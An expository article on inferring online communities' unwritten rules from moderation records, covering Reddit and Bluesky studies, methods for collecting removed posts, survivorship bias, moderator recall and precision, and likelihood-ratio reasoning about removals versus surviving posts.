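# Inferring a Group's Unwritten Rules from What Its Moderators Remove and What They Leave

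## Stated rules, enforced rules and what enforcement leaves behind

Few online communities write down every rule they enforce. A newcomer can read the published rules, if there are any, but has to infer the rest from the posts on display and the occasional notice that a moderator removed something. Reddit, a discussion site, consists of communities called subreddits that largely govern themselves. One person posted something they thought fit the aesthetic of a subreddit about vaporwave, a style of music and imagery that reuses commercial material from the 1980s and 1990s. A moderator removed the post because "it didn't fit the aesthetic of the sub".

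In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) collected 907 responses from Reddit users who had just had a post removed. Some 73% had not suspected that their post would be removed, although nearly half said they had read the subreddit's rules before posting. Many argued that they had seen similar posts on the same subreddit. Looking at existing posts and posting something similar is roughly what a careful newcomer ought to do. These users had either misjudged the rule or judged it correctly and been unlucky in their moderator, and they could not tell which from the public page.

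How much a newcomer needs to read depends on the group. In some subreddits, members adopt a vocabulary and style that they may not use elsewhere on Reddit. According to *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026), a comment there from someone who has read nothing will probably look out of place. In a looser subreddit, the same comment would not stand out. The paper recommends reading the published rules as probably the quickest way to get a sense of a community's norms, but warns that some strong norms do not come from the people in charge.

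### Three meanings of a rule

The word "rule" can refer to three things, which may differ. A **stated rule** is one the group has written down and published. An **enforced rule** is a pattern that moderators' decisions follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. A **shared norm** is what members regard as acceptable.

All of these differ on ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion they are open to changing and others argue against it. Someone whose view shifts awards the persuasive commenter a "delta", a point shown beside the commenter's name. For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) obtained about three months of the moderators' private records from 2021, then asked 798 members what they thought of the rules and what they would do with particular comments reported for breaking them.

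Rule 4 allows a delta only for a change of view, which excludes joke and sarcastic deltas. Members rated the rule 4.5 out of 5, but the moderators enforced it less strictly than it is written. They tended to warn people before removing anything under it, and one of them preferred to let users award deltas "for whatever reason they choose".

Under Rule 1, the gap is instead between what moderators remove and what members expect or want removed. The rule requires a direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. Members also rated this rule 4.5. Moderators removed 80% of the comments that users had reported under it, whereas members predicted that they would remove 39% and would themselves have removed slightly fewer. Two members judged each of 244 such comments, and both wanted removal in only 32 cases. People who endorse a rule's wording may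 still tolerate most of what moderators remove under it.

Each reported comment is one that its author thought fit to post and a reader did not, so these gaps probably overstate the disagreement across the whole forum. But ignorance of the written rules does not fully explain them. When members had the list of rules in front of them, they marked violations at a rate closer to the moderators' own, but they were not clearly better at picking out the same comments. The moderators' decisions also varied. When four of them relabelled a small set of old comments, they departed from the original decision 26% of the time. An enforced rule is therefore a tendency in many people's decisions, and attempts to infer it should allow for noise.

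### How much communities write down

In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) gathered 67,545 distinct rules from 5,225 subreddits that accounted for about two thirds of Reddit's activity between 2018 and 2023. The median subreddit had seven rules, and the average rose from about four in the quietest subreddits to about nine in the busiest. About 90% had a rule about the content of posts, 44% had one about format, and 21% had one about who may take part. More subreddits had at least one prohibition (88%) than had at least one rule describing what members should do (72%).

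Smaller groups often publish no rules. In an earlier sample of 1,000 subreddits, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues found that 523 had rules, and they estimated that only about a quarter of a wider set of 100,000 did (*Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, 2018).

The reasons given for removals differ from the published rules. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) sorted removal reasons by keyword. The most common, with 87,123 posts, was that the author had too little karma, the running score of votes that an account has earned. Another 37,972 posts came from accounts without verification, and 24,266 from accounts that were too new. Prohibited content accounted for 8,129. Leibmann and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of communities had a published rule that mentioned karma or voting. The two samples differ, and automatic filters can send out account-based explanations in bulk, so the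 comparison is rough. Still, many removals carry no information about what a post may say, so it would be a mistake to treat every removed post as an example of forbidden speech.

### What can happen to a post

Reddit's moderators are unpaid members of the communities they moderate. They find some violations while reading, but nobody can read everything in a large subreddit, so most of the work starts with a flag. Members report posts, and a program called AutoModerator checks posts against patterns the moderators have set and flags or holds any match. Reddit also runs its own spam filters. Flagged and held items collect in the moderation queue, where a moderator approves or removes each one.

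*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators about this queue, and all but four used it. Many worked through it as a checklist. One described clearing up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds an item. Most, though, regularly left the queue to look at the surrounding conversation or the author's history. An approval may therefore reflect either careful judgement or a quick glance.

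Android Authority reported in 2026 that Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a subreddit's rule, whereas AutoModerator usually looks for particular words or patterns. Moderators choose whether Rules Hub flags a suspected violation or removes it outright. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities before a wider release.

Ordinary members enforce norms too. On NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories, readers are supposed to treat every story as true. Interviewees in *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) explained that when newcomers broke this rule, members downvoted their comments until Reddit's interface hid them, so no moderator had to act.

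An **enforcement trace** is any record that moderation leaves, such as a removal, an approval, a label, a ban or a moderator's explanation. Whether a post leaves a trace depends on how far it gets through the moderation process.

Some posts are never submitted. The vaporwave poster planned to submit less in future, and another respondent to Jhaver and colleagues' survey rarely posted for fear of missing something in each subreddit's long list of rules. About a third of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to post in the same subreddit again. Members who know the rules well also hold back posts that would break them, so a rule that everyone obeys can leave no violations to find.

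AutoModerator or a spam filter catches other posts before they appear and holds them in a queue that only moderators can see. A post that a moderator releases looks like any other in the forum, and ordinary readers have no sign that the rest were ever written.

Other posts appear and are later removed. When a comment is removed, readers may find "Comment removed by moderator" in place of the text, as in an example from ChangeMyView in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), and a moderator may add a reason. The removal of a post that opens a thread can be harder to notice, because Reddit did not automatically notify the author, who could still see the post on their profile page. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, 42% of respondents learned of the removal from the researchers' invitation. Readers can see that a comment was removed but not what it said, and recovering the text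 requires private logs or a copy made before the removal. Koshy and colleagues suggest that this is one reason ChangeMyView's members predicted removals so badly, even though its moderators explain most of them in public.

A **surviving post** may have stayed up because a moderator reviewed and approved it, or because no member reported it, no filter matched it and no moderator happened to read it. Approvals are recorded in the moderators' log and not on the public page, so readers see an unreviewed post as just as acceptable as an approved one. Unreviewed posts can include plain violations, and *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) gives undetected antisocial behaviour as one reason to improve how moderators review posts.

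### The survivorship problem

It is an error to judge a whole population from only the members that passed a filter, and a famous example comes from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald, who worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, studied how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that came back. Returning aircraft had many holes in some places and few in others. Putting armour where the most holes were would be a mistake, because aircraft hit in the worst places had not returned and nobody could count their holes.

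Wald's method used the number of aircraft lost, together with an assumption about where hits would fall if every aircraft came home. Suppose the engines make up a fifth of the exposed area, while returning aircraft carry only a twentieth of their holes there. The missing holes are on the missing aircraft, so engine hits are the dangerous ones. (Popular versions add a scene in which Wald corrects a group of officers. The memoranda that Wald left contain the mathematics and no such scene.)

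Someone reading a forum faces the same survivorship problem with less information. Wald knew how many aircraft had failed to return, but the reader seldom knows how many posts are missing and has no independent estimate of what people would have written without moderation. A kind of post may be absent because moderators remove it or because members don't want to write it, and the kinds that do appear may be allowed or may have been missed by moderators.

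### An invented forum

Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments, of which 5,000 break the enforced rule, meaning that its moderators would judge them violations if they examined them properly. The moderators remove 500 of those 5,000. They also mistakenly remove 100 of the 95,000 comments that comply.

| | Removed | Still online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the enforced rule | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
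| Complies | 100 | 94,900 | 95,000 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

The 4,500 are **missed violations** and the 100 are **wrongful removals**. **Recall** is the share of all violations that the moderators caught (500 out of 5,000, or 10%). **Precision** is the share of their removals that were really violations (500 out of 600, or about 83%). An auditor with access to the 600 removed comments could estimate precision by rereading them, but would have to search the 99,400 comments the moderators left up to estimate recall.

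The same measures apply to a **classifier**, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new posts into classes such as "remove" and "keep". Its scores depend on what its makers count as the right answer. A classifier that copied every decision on the invented forum would score perfectly against the moderators' record but still miss nine in ten violations.

People increasingly want programs to follow norms that no one has fully written down. A tool that works only from the published rules can go wrong where practice has drifted from them. Given only the text of ChangeMyView's Rule 4, for example, it would have grounds to remove joke deltas that the moderators allow. A program that writes for a community also needs the unwritten norms. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of AI-generated support in online health communities, tried to infer those norms from votes. The researchers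 took ten posts from each of five subreddits and had two coders compare the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to each post, then write down the norms that would explain the difference.

Votes show what members like, which may not be what moderators enforce. Moderators' decisions are closer to the enforced rule, but they cover few posts. The easy way to fill the gap is to count everything still online as acceptable. On the invented forum, a developer who did that would train the program on 5,000 violations, 4,500 of them wrongly labeled "acceptable".

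## Collecting removed posts, and what each method misses

A developer who wants better training data than a forum's public page provides has to find out what the moderators removed. Some methods recover the text of a removed comment but not the reason for its removal, and others recover only the reason. All of them miss some removals, and the missing ones are rarely a random sample.

### Copying comments before moderators reach them

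The most direct method is to copy every comment when it appears and check later which ones are gone. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) used this method on Reddit from May 2016 to March 2017. A program continuously read new comments through Reddit's API, which lets outside software request data, and logged each one. The stream left out private subreddits and any that chose not to appear in r/all, Reddit's site-wide feed.

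A day later, the program requested each comment again by its ID. The API returned "removed" in place of the text if a moderator or one of Reddit's own staff had taken the comment down, and "deleted" if the author had. For every comment marked "removed", the program retrieved the original text, author and subreddit from its log.

This produced 4,605,947 removed comments, many of which had probably broken no rule. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) discarded 101,502 notices that AutoModerator had posted to explain other removals. They also discarded 1,051,623 replies to removed comments, nearly a quarter of the collection, because moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes removes all its replies. Some of these replies no doubt broke a rule themselves, but keeping them all would have trained a classifier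 to treat ordinary replies as violations.

After dropping subreddits whose members mostly write in languages other than English, the researchers had more than three million comments from 41,097 subreddits. They then kept only the subreddits with at least 5,000 removals, so that each would have enough examples to train a classifier. That left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits, which averaged 5.76 million subscribers. The norms they extracted are therefore mostly those of very large communities, and a group with a few hundred members would not have qualified.

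The collected data doesn't include the reasons for removal. A comment is marked "removed" whether a human moderator, AutoModerator or Reddit's staff took it down, and whether the decision was right or wrong. On the invented forum, the method could recover at most the text of the 600 removed comments, but it wouldn't show which 500 were violations and which 100 were wrongly removed.

The 24-hour wait also causes errors. The researchers understood that moderators make most removals within a day, but a comment that a moderator removed on the second day counts as a survivor. So does one that AutoModerator removed and a human restored within the day, which reflects the final decision but leaves out the initial removal. If AutoModerator or a spam filter stopped a comment before it reached the stream, the log has no copy of it. The collection is therefore likely to have the fewest examples for rules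 that a community has automated, which tend to be the ones its moderators find easiest to define.

### Finding moderators who explain themselves

Some moderators reply to a comment they have removed and name the rule it broke. To build NormVio, a dataset of rule violations on Reddit, researchers collected these replies. They started with the 100,000 subreddits that had the most subscribers in April 2021 and fetched each one's list of moderators and each moderator's latest 500 comments. They kept a comment only if it replied to a removed comment and either gave a rule's number ("this comment violates Rule 2") or repeated the rule's exact wording. They then collected the conversation that led up to each removal and searched for the removed comment itself in Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit first released in 2015.

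Pushshift had the text of about 20,000 of the removed comments but lacked another 21,000, so for roughly half the removals the researchers had an explanation and the conversation but not the comment itself. For comparison, they added about 32,000 conversations in which no moderator had intervened, matching each removal with up to two conversations of similar length under the same post. Some of these probably contain violations that the moderators missed.

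Subreddits word their rules in many ways, so the researchers trained classifiers to sort rules into 21 types. The classifiers averaged 75 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, but scored 96 on rules against trolling and only 46 on rules against low-quality content. A "low quality" label in NormVio is therefore much less reliable than a "trolling" label.

The finished dataset covers about 3,200 of the 100,000 subreddits. Some of the others may have removed little, but many will have moderators who remove comments silently, explain removals in private messages or use their own words. In a pilot study, the researchers found nearly the same mix of violation types in removals with an explicitly named rule as in those where they had to infer the rule from the moderator's comment. This is some evidence that missing the loosely worded explanations doesn't skew the mix much,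 but it doesn't show what silent moderators remove.

The habits of a few communities can dominate this kind of data. In the keyword counts from *Who, Why, and How*, all 818 posts removed as off-topic came from four subreddits, although many more surely object to off-topic posts. The posts removed for lack of verification came from only 69 subreddits.

NormVio also misses comments removed under unwritten rules, because a comment enters the dataset only if a moderator cites a published rule by number or repeats its text. These citations can still show how broadly moderators read written rules and which ones they seldom use.

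### Reading the moderators' log

To read subreddits' private moderation logs, researchers need separate permission from the moderators of every community they study (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*). The effort can be worthwhile, since private logs from 126 subreddits, covering more than 900 moderators, showed far more human work than the publicly visible actions did.

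A few subreddits publish their moderation logs. Their moderators invite a bot called publicmodlogs to join the team, and it copies the log to a public feed. For *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, Guo and Caine (2025) collected up to 500 recent entries from each of the 340 subreddits taking part in October 2019. Each entry gave the time, the action, the names of the moderator and the author, and the content of the post or comment. They collected 36,514 entries covering about three months, an average of 107 per subreddit, which suggests that many of the subreddits needed little moderation.

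Public logs fill several of the gaps that copying leaves. They record approvals, so a researcher can distinguish at least some of the comments that a moderator examined from those that nobody did. They include removals by bots, even immediate ones that keep a comment out of an archive such as Pushshift. They also preserve the order of events. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of disputes between moderators, gives the example of a comment that AutoModerator removed because of a word filter, one human moderator restored, and another removed again. A program that checked the comment only once, after 24 hours, would have recorded one removal or none.

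Alipour and colleagues studied five years of logs from 24 subreddits, containing 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments. Only 594,000 of those comments, about 16%, had an interpretable reason attached to any action. Almost 40% of the comments were logged because moderators had put the whole conversation under review, so an entry may again reflect where a comment was posted more than what it said. By a rough count, bots carried out 44% of the actions. The count treated an account as a bot if its name contained "auto", "bot" or "modlogs", so it would mistake a bot with an ordinary username for a person.

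Some datasets drawn from the logs omit approvals. For example, the 2018 data in *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) has only three kinds of action, none of which is approval.

Communities that opt in are also unusual. Cryptocurrency and link-sharing subreddits are heavily over-represented in that 2018 data. *Bottom-up systems at scale* suggests that their moderators, who mainly deal with spam, have a particular incentive to show that they moderate transparently. Alipour and colleagues selected subreddits with many entries and disputes, and ended up mainly with political and controversial ones, including r/conspiracy and r/socialism. A rule inferred from either group may not hold in other kinds of communities, such as a gardening forum.

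Lemmy, open-source software for running Reddit-like forums, has a built-in public moderation log. Communities don't have to opt in, which removes one source of bias, but people who chose Lemmy over Reddit may be unusual.

### Labels and legal notices

On Bluesky, a social network for short posts, anyone can run a moderation service, and users can choose which services to subscribe to. A service attaches labels to posts, such as "rude" or "threat". Often the label only adds a warning or hides the post from some users, so researchers can still study the text. Bluesky runs its own service and publishes the labels. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), researchers collected more than 22 million of these labels, issued between April 2023 and October 2025.

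Bluesky's full stream of posts is also public, so researchers can draw a random sample from everything people posted, judge it themselves and count what the moderators missed. An auditor of the invented forum would badly want to do the same. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used this method on 1,000 posts from 2025 to estimate recall.

The label stream is less informative about individual decisions. It gives no reason beyond the label's name, and a post without a label may have passed a review or never had one. Outsiders also can't be sure which labels came from people. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* concluded that humans had probably issued the three labels it used, because the delay between post and label was long and inconsistent. The labels are also the categories of a company moderating a whole network, so a small group's unwritten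 rules would show up only if the group ran its own labelling service.

The European Union's Digital Services Act created another source by requiring a hosting service that restricts someone's content or account to send that person a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies; the facts behind it; any use of automation; the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it; and the options for redress. Online platforms also submit their statements to the European Commission's Transparency Database, in a fixed format and without personal data.

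The database doesn't include the posts. Someone can learn that a platform removed a post under its hate speech policy, but can't read the post to see what the platform counted as hate speech. The entries are also flawed. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that social media platforms formally comply but omit many optional details, and that their entries differ significantly from their own transparency reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also describes inconsistent data from many platforms.

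Researchers have used language models to link statements to the relevant parts of a platform's terms of service. This could help show which stated rules a platform relies on, but it could not reveal an unwritten exception to those rules. Finding an exception requires comparing posts the platform removed with similar posts it left up.

### Posts that vanish before collection

Researchers have to copy posts before moderators remove them. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They had not set up a collection in advance, so they used one that other researchers had made for a different purpose. For that collection, a program had checked the pages of 2,551 US news publishers every day through CrowdTangle, Facebook's transparency tool. CrowdTangle had no data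 on posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and it dropped published posts some time after they were deleted.

Goldstein and colleagues found 10,811 posts that were present in one daily check and missing later. They could not tell which of these Facebook had removed and which the publishers had deleted. In normal times, the median post that disappeared had lasted 21 hours. That estimate is uncertain because the data missed posts that appeared and disappeared between two checks, which makes the median too long, and the researchers counted a post's life only up to the last check that found it, which makes it too short.

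Suppose a program visits a forum once every 24 hours, and a comment posted at a random time stays up for *L* hours, where *L* is less than 24. The chance that the program visits while the comment is up is *L*/24.

Suppose the invented forum's moderators removed 300 of the 600 comments after two hours and the other 300 after twelve. The program would copy about 25 of the quick removals (300 × 2/24) and 150 of the slow ones (300 × 12/24). Slow removals would make up 86% of the record but only half of all removals. If moderators remove blatant insults quickly and take longer over borderline sarcasm, a reader of the record would think the moderators care mostly about sarcasm.

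A researcher who knows that a copied comment lasted *L* hours can correct for this by counting it 24/*L* times. The 25 quick removals then count twelve times each and the 150 slow ones twice each, which restores the original 300 of each. But no weighting can recover comments that a filter stopped immediately, because the program could not copy them. Where a platform reviews posts before publishing them, as some in China do, an outside observer may never see the most important removals.

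Pushshift copied comments as people posted them, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. According to Guo and Caine, it stored only what moderation bots had not already removed. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) warns that the archive may also lack posts that Reddit flagged as spam, and those that moderators or users removed, edited or deleted before it could copy them. For January 2023 alone, the archive held more than 253 million comments and 36 million posts from 336,949 subreddits. That size makes it easy to overlook the gaps, which are in the removed comments. The 21,000 that NormVio's makers failed to find may be an example.

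### What researchers can still obtain

Most of the work on Reddit described so far relied on access that has ended or soon will. Reddit restricted its API in April 2023. In a letter to the company, US Representative Lofgren (2024) wrote that Reddit had been aiming at large AI companies but had also affected many research tools and archives. Pushshift stopped being an open archive, and Reddit later allowed it to serve only moderators. This damaged older datasets as well as new projects. To protect users' privacy, NormVio was released with comment IDs instead of their text, which other researchers had to fetch from Pushshift.

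In August 2025, Reddit announced that it would block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from saving individual posts, comments and profiles. The Wayback Machine would be able to save only the site's homepage (Willison, 2025, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*).

Reddit limited access further in the autumn of 2026. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) gives the timetable. Reddit set October 31, 2026 as the last day for new requests for public API access, and November 13 as the end of its RSS feeds, which let software follow a page without logging in. On January 12, 2027 it will begin cutting off people who have not registered or responded to its messages. In March, public access will end for everyone else except partners with written agreements. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes Reddit's administrators, who gave large-scale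 scraping as the reason for dropping RSS. Reddit is also closing its pages to readers without an account, according to Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026).

As of December 2026, newcomers can no longer start a save-and-recheck project on Reddit by the public route, and people who already have access may lose it within weeks or months. Guo and Caine also read the public moderation logs through Reddit's API, so that source may be lost too.

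Reddit has an official programme for academics, Reddit for Researchers. *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, by OpenMined, which helps to run the programme, describes a trial with dozens of researchers. But at a conference in October 2025, Ari Stillman, a researcher outside the trial, complained that the promised programme had failed to materialise (Snurb, 2025, *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*).

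Other researchers use unofficial archives. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, used old Reddit posts from the Arctic Shift archive and checked the archive against 1,000 recent posts from each community, fetched through the official API. This is a sensible test of whether an archive holds posts that are still online, but a poor test of whether it captured posts before moderators removed them, which matters for studying enforcement.

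European law may not help researchers much in getting data from Reddit. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get data from very large platforms, but Reddit was not classed as one when Lofgren wrote in August 2024. Researchers have also struggled to use Article 40 where it does apply, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*.

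More enforcement may move out of public view as moderators adopt Rules Hub. It gives them logs of how each rule performs, according to Social Media Today. Those logs could be an excellent record of which rules are enforced, but outsiders would need the moderators' permission to read them.

Bluesky's labels, the Transparency Database, and the dataset of 2.8 million removed comments from 2016 and 2017 are still public. The table compares what each method records when it works as intended.

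| Method | Removed text | Reason | Approvals | Blocks before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save and recheck | Yes, if copied in time | No | No | No |
| Moderators' replies (NormVio) | Only if an archive has it | Yes, the published rule cited | No | At most the reply, without the text |
| Public moderation logs | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, though some datasets omit them | Yes, for AutoModerator |
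| Bluesky's public labels | Collected separately, often still online | Name of the label only | No | No |
| Digital Services Act statements | No | Yes, in varying detail | No | Not marked separately |

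## How much a removal or a surviving post tells

How much someone can conclude from a removal or a surviving post depends on how many violations the moderators miss and how often they remove something the enforced rule allows. The moderators on the invented forum miss nine violations in ten, and measurements of real platforms have found similar rates.

### Violations that stay up

The best recent measurement comes from *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, which covers 10.6 million labels that Bluesky's own service attached to posts in 2025. Two of the researchers read 1,000 labelled posts and another 1,000 drawn at random from the full stream, and judged each safe or unsafe under Bluesky's published definitions. A third settled their disagreements.

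In the random sample they found 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%. In the labelled sample they agreed with Bluesky's label on 83.7% of posts. Bluesky's labels were therefore usually right, but a missing label was little evidence that a post was safe.

Software applies most of Bluesky's labels for sexual and graphic images, and it had caught six of the ten unsafe posts of those kinds. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17 unsafe posts, which were of kinds that people mostly label by hand, such as rude or threatening posts. A rude post that nobody reports will usually stay unlabelled.

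Because the estimate rests on only 27 violations, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. Mistakes by the people who read the posts also affect it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates violations every day, and points out that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate far more than misses do. If the Bluesky researchers wrongly marked just 1% of the safe posts as unsafe, about ten of their 27 violations were actually safe posts, and the recall was nearer 35%.

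The precision figure gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, because the researchers drew about 111 posts for each of nine labels. They agreed with every "porn" label in the sample but with only about half of the "rude" ones. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it would raise the overall precision to about 95%, because most of the labels Bluesky applied were "porn". The score for "rude" may be low partly because nearly all of those posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation.

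How much a surviving post reveals also depends on its age. Bluesky applied half of its "porn" labels within six seconds of the post, but the median delay was more than eight days for "rude" labels and about 13 days for "intolerant" ones. A sample of three-day-old posts will therefore include many rude ones that Bluesky hasn't labeled yet.

Earlier figures for Reddit are lower still. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of the 100 large subreddits for which Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected removed comments. They counted a comment as a violation if it broke any of eight norms that most of these subreddits enforce, including those against personal attacks, bigotry and abuse of moderators.

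The researchers trained one classifier per subreddit on its removed and surviving comments, because most comments break no norm and reading a random sample would have been slow. They flagged a surviving comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers predicted its removal, and paid trained annotators to judge a sample of the flagged comments, with three annotators per comment. One of the researchers also read unflagged comments and found that about 1% of them broke a norm.

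On r/videos, for example, the classifiers flagged about 25% of the surviving comments, and the annotators confirmed roughly a fifth of the flagged ones they read. With a rate of 1% for the unflagged comments, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01, or just under 6% of surviving comments. The researchers repeated this kind of calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to see how much the estimate varied.

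Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of surviving comments broke a norm in 2016–17, compared with 4.28% in December 2020. Moderators removed 4.86% of all violating comments in the first period and 10.54% in the second.

Removal rates varied widely by type of violation. In 2016–17, moderators removed about 35% of pornographic links and 26% of comments abusing or criticising moderators, but only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar slurs and of inflammatory political claims. AutoModerator can recognise a link to a pornographic site from its address, but telling an inflammatory political claim from an ordinary one takes some judgement.

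Readers could not easily have identified the missed violations from other members' reactions. In 2016–17, those comments had a lower average score than comments in general (about 7 versus 10) but drew about as many replies.

These recall figures may be too low when measured against the rule each subreddit enforces, because some subreddits allow things that most forbid. Park and colleagues found that about 14% of surviving comments on r/politics broke one of the eight norms, and its moderators may tolerate some of them. Such tolerance probably isn't the main explanation, since 5.26% of surviving comments still broke a norm after the researchers left out political and adult subreddits. The researchers also ignored local rules and judged comments without their context, so they will have missed some violations.

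Local rules seem to account for many removals. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, only about three in ten removed comments broke any of the eight norms. The others broke a rule specific to their subreddit or no rule at all.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, estimated recall for personal attacks alone, in six subreddits in December 2022. They labelled a few hundred surviving comments from each, estimated how many attacks were still online, and compared that with the number of comments the moderators had removed. They did not have the text of every removed comment, so they assumed that each one was a personal attack. Their estimates are therefore upper bounds, including about 10% in r/politics, 13% in r/AskReddit, 41% in r/sex and 84% in r/legaladvice. The last is probably far too high, because moderators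 there removed 7.65% of all comments, many of them for being off topic.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but Wei and colleagues show that high accuracy could mean little. Their filter, built from ten words associated with toxic comments, was right about nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments from news sites but caught only a third of the toxic ones. On the invented forum, the moderators decide correctly on 95.4% of comments, but they would still be right about 95% if they removed nothing.

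Measuring recall requires a large sample when violations are rare. According to Wei and colleagues, estimating a violation rate of 5.9% to within a fifth of its value takes about 1,500 randomly chosen comments, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. Counting user reports takes less work but is a poor substitute. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to violating content.

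### Removals that moderators dispute

Moderators sometimes overrule each other. Alipour and colleagues called a case disputed if two or more moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment. In their logs from mostly political subreddits, disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of approvals and removals.

Most disputes consisted of a person undoing a bot's work. In 87% of them a bot acted first and a human last, and in 93% of those the human approved the comment straight after the bot had removed it. (Elsewhere the paper attributes 54% of disputed actions to cases with only human moderators. That is hard to reconcile with the 87%, so the exact split is doubtful.)

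Many of the bots' mistakes came from crude keyword filters. One subreddit banned transgender topics, and AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren". Another filter, meant to catch racism, removed a comment whose author had jokingly called himself a "europoor".

The lack of a dispute doesn't show that a removal was right. In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one in which somebody described scrolling through the comments "like an idiot". Humans rarely reversed those removals. The moderators may have wanted a filter that blunt, or they may never have checked what it caught.

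Disputes were relatively common over trolling, which made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Rules on format, such as a minimum comment length, seldom caused disputes. When one human overruled another, the one who overruled had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct novices, but 51 days is a small gap among people who may have moderated for years.

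Researchers also tested whether language models could predict moderators' final decisions. They took 1,000 comments from each subreddit, half of which moderators had finally approved, and gave six models each comment with its subreddit's name, description and rules. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 where a human had overruled a bot. Where humans had disagreed with each other, it scored about 0.51, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

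Stronger models have appeared since, and they might do better. However, part of the problem is that the text alone doesn't settle the matter. To measure this, the researchers trained a smaller model to predict decisions and calculated, for each comment,

log₂ *p*(decision | text) − log₂ *p*(decision).

The first probability is the one the model gives to the actual decision after reading the comment, and the second comes from a baseline that ignores the text. If half of all comments are approved, the baseline probability is 0.5. If the model then gives the actual decision a 90% probability, the comment scores about 0.85 bits. If the model gives it only 40%, the score is about −0.32 bits, because the text was misleading.

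Disputes between humans scored lower on this measure than undisputed human decisions, but cases where a human had overruled a bot scored higher. It is easy to tell from the text that "entrenched" is harmless, and much harder to predict how two moderators will settle an argument about whether someone was trolling. Undisputed decisions involving bots were also hard to predict, possibly because bots often act on something outside the text, such as the author's karma.

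A reversed bot removal is fairly good evidence that the rule doesn't cover that comment. A dispute between humans is better read as a sign that the comment is a borderline case, whichever way the dispute ended.

### Weighing removals against survivals

Suppose a newcomer to the invented forum wants to know whether it allows jokes about other members' spelling, and assume for now that its moderators forbid either all such jokes or none. The moderators remove each joke with probability 0.1 (500 out of 5,000) if the jokes are forbidden and about 0.001 (100 out of 95,000) if they are allowed.

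The **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. For a single removed joke, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ (100/95,000) = 95, so the removal favours "forbidden" by 95 to 1.

The newcomer multiplies this ratio by the odds they started with. If they think one in 20 kinds of comment is forbidden, their starting odds are 1 to 19. After one removal the odds are 95 to 19, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. This equals the forum's precision because one in 20 comments on the forum also breaks the rule.

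A surviving joke is much weaker evidence. A joke survives with probability 0.9 if the jokes are forbidden and about 0.999 if they are allowed, so its survival favours "allowed" by only 1.11 to 1. The newcomer would have to see 44 jokes survive, with none removed, to have evidence for "allowed" as strong as the evidence one removal gives for "forbidden" (the unrounded ratio multiplied by itself 44 times is just over 95).

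If the moderators caught 90% of violations, a forbidden joke would survive one time in ten. Each surviving joke would then favour "allowed" by about 10 to 1, and two together would favour it by more than 95 to 1.

The table repeats the calculation with some removal rates found by Park and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. It uses the invented forum's rate of wrongful removals throughout because nobody has measured the real rates.

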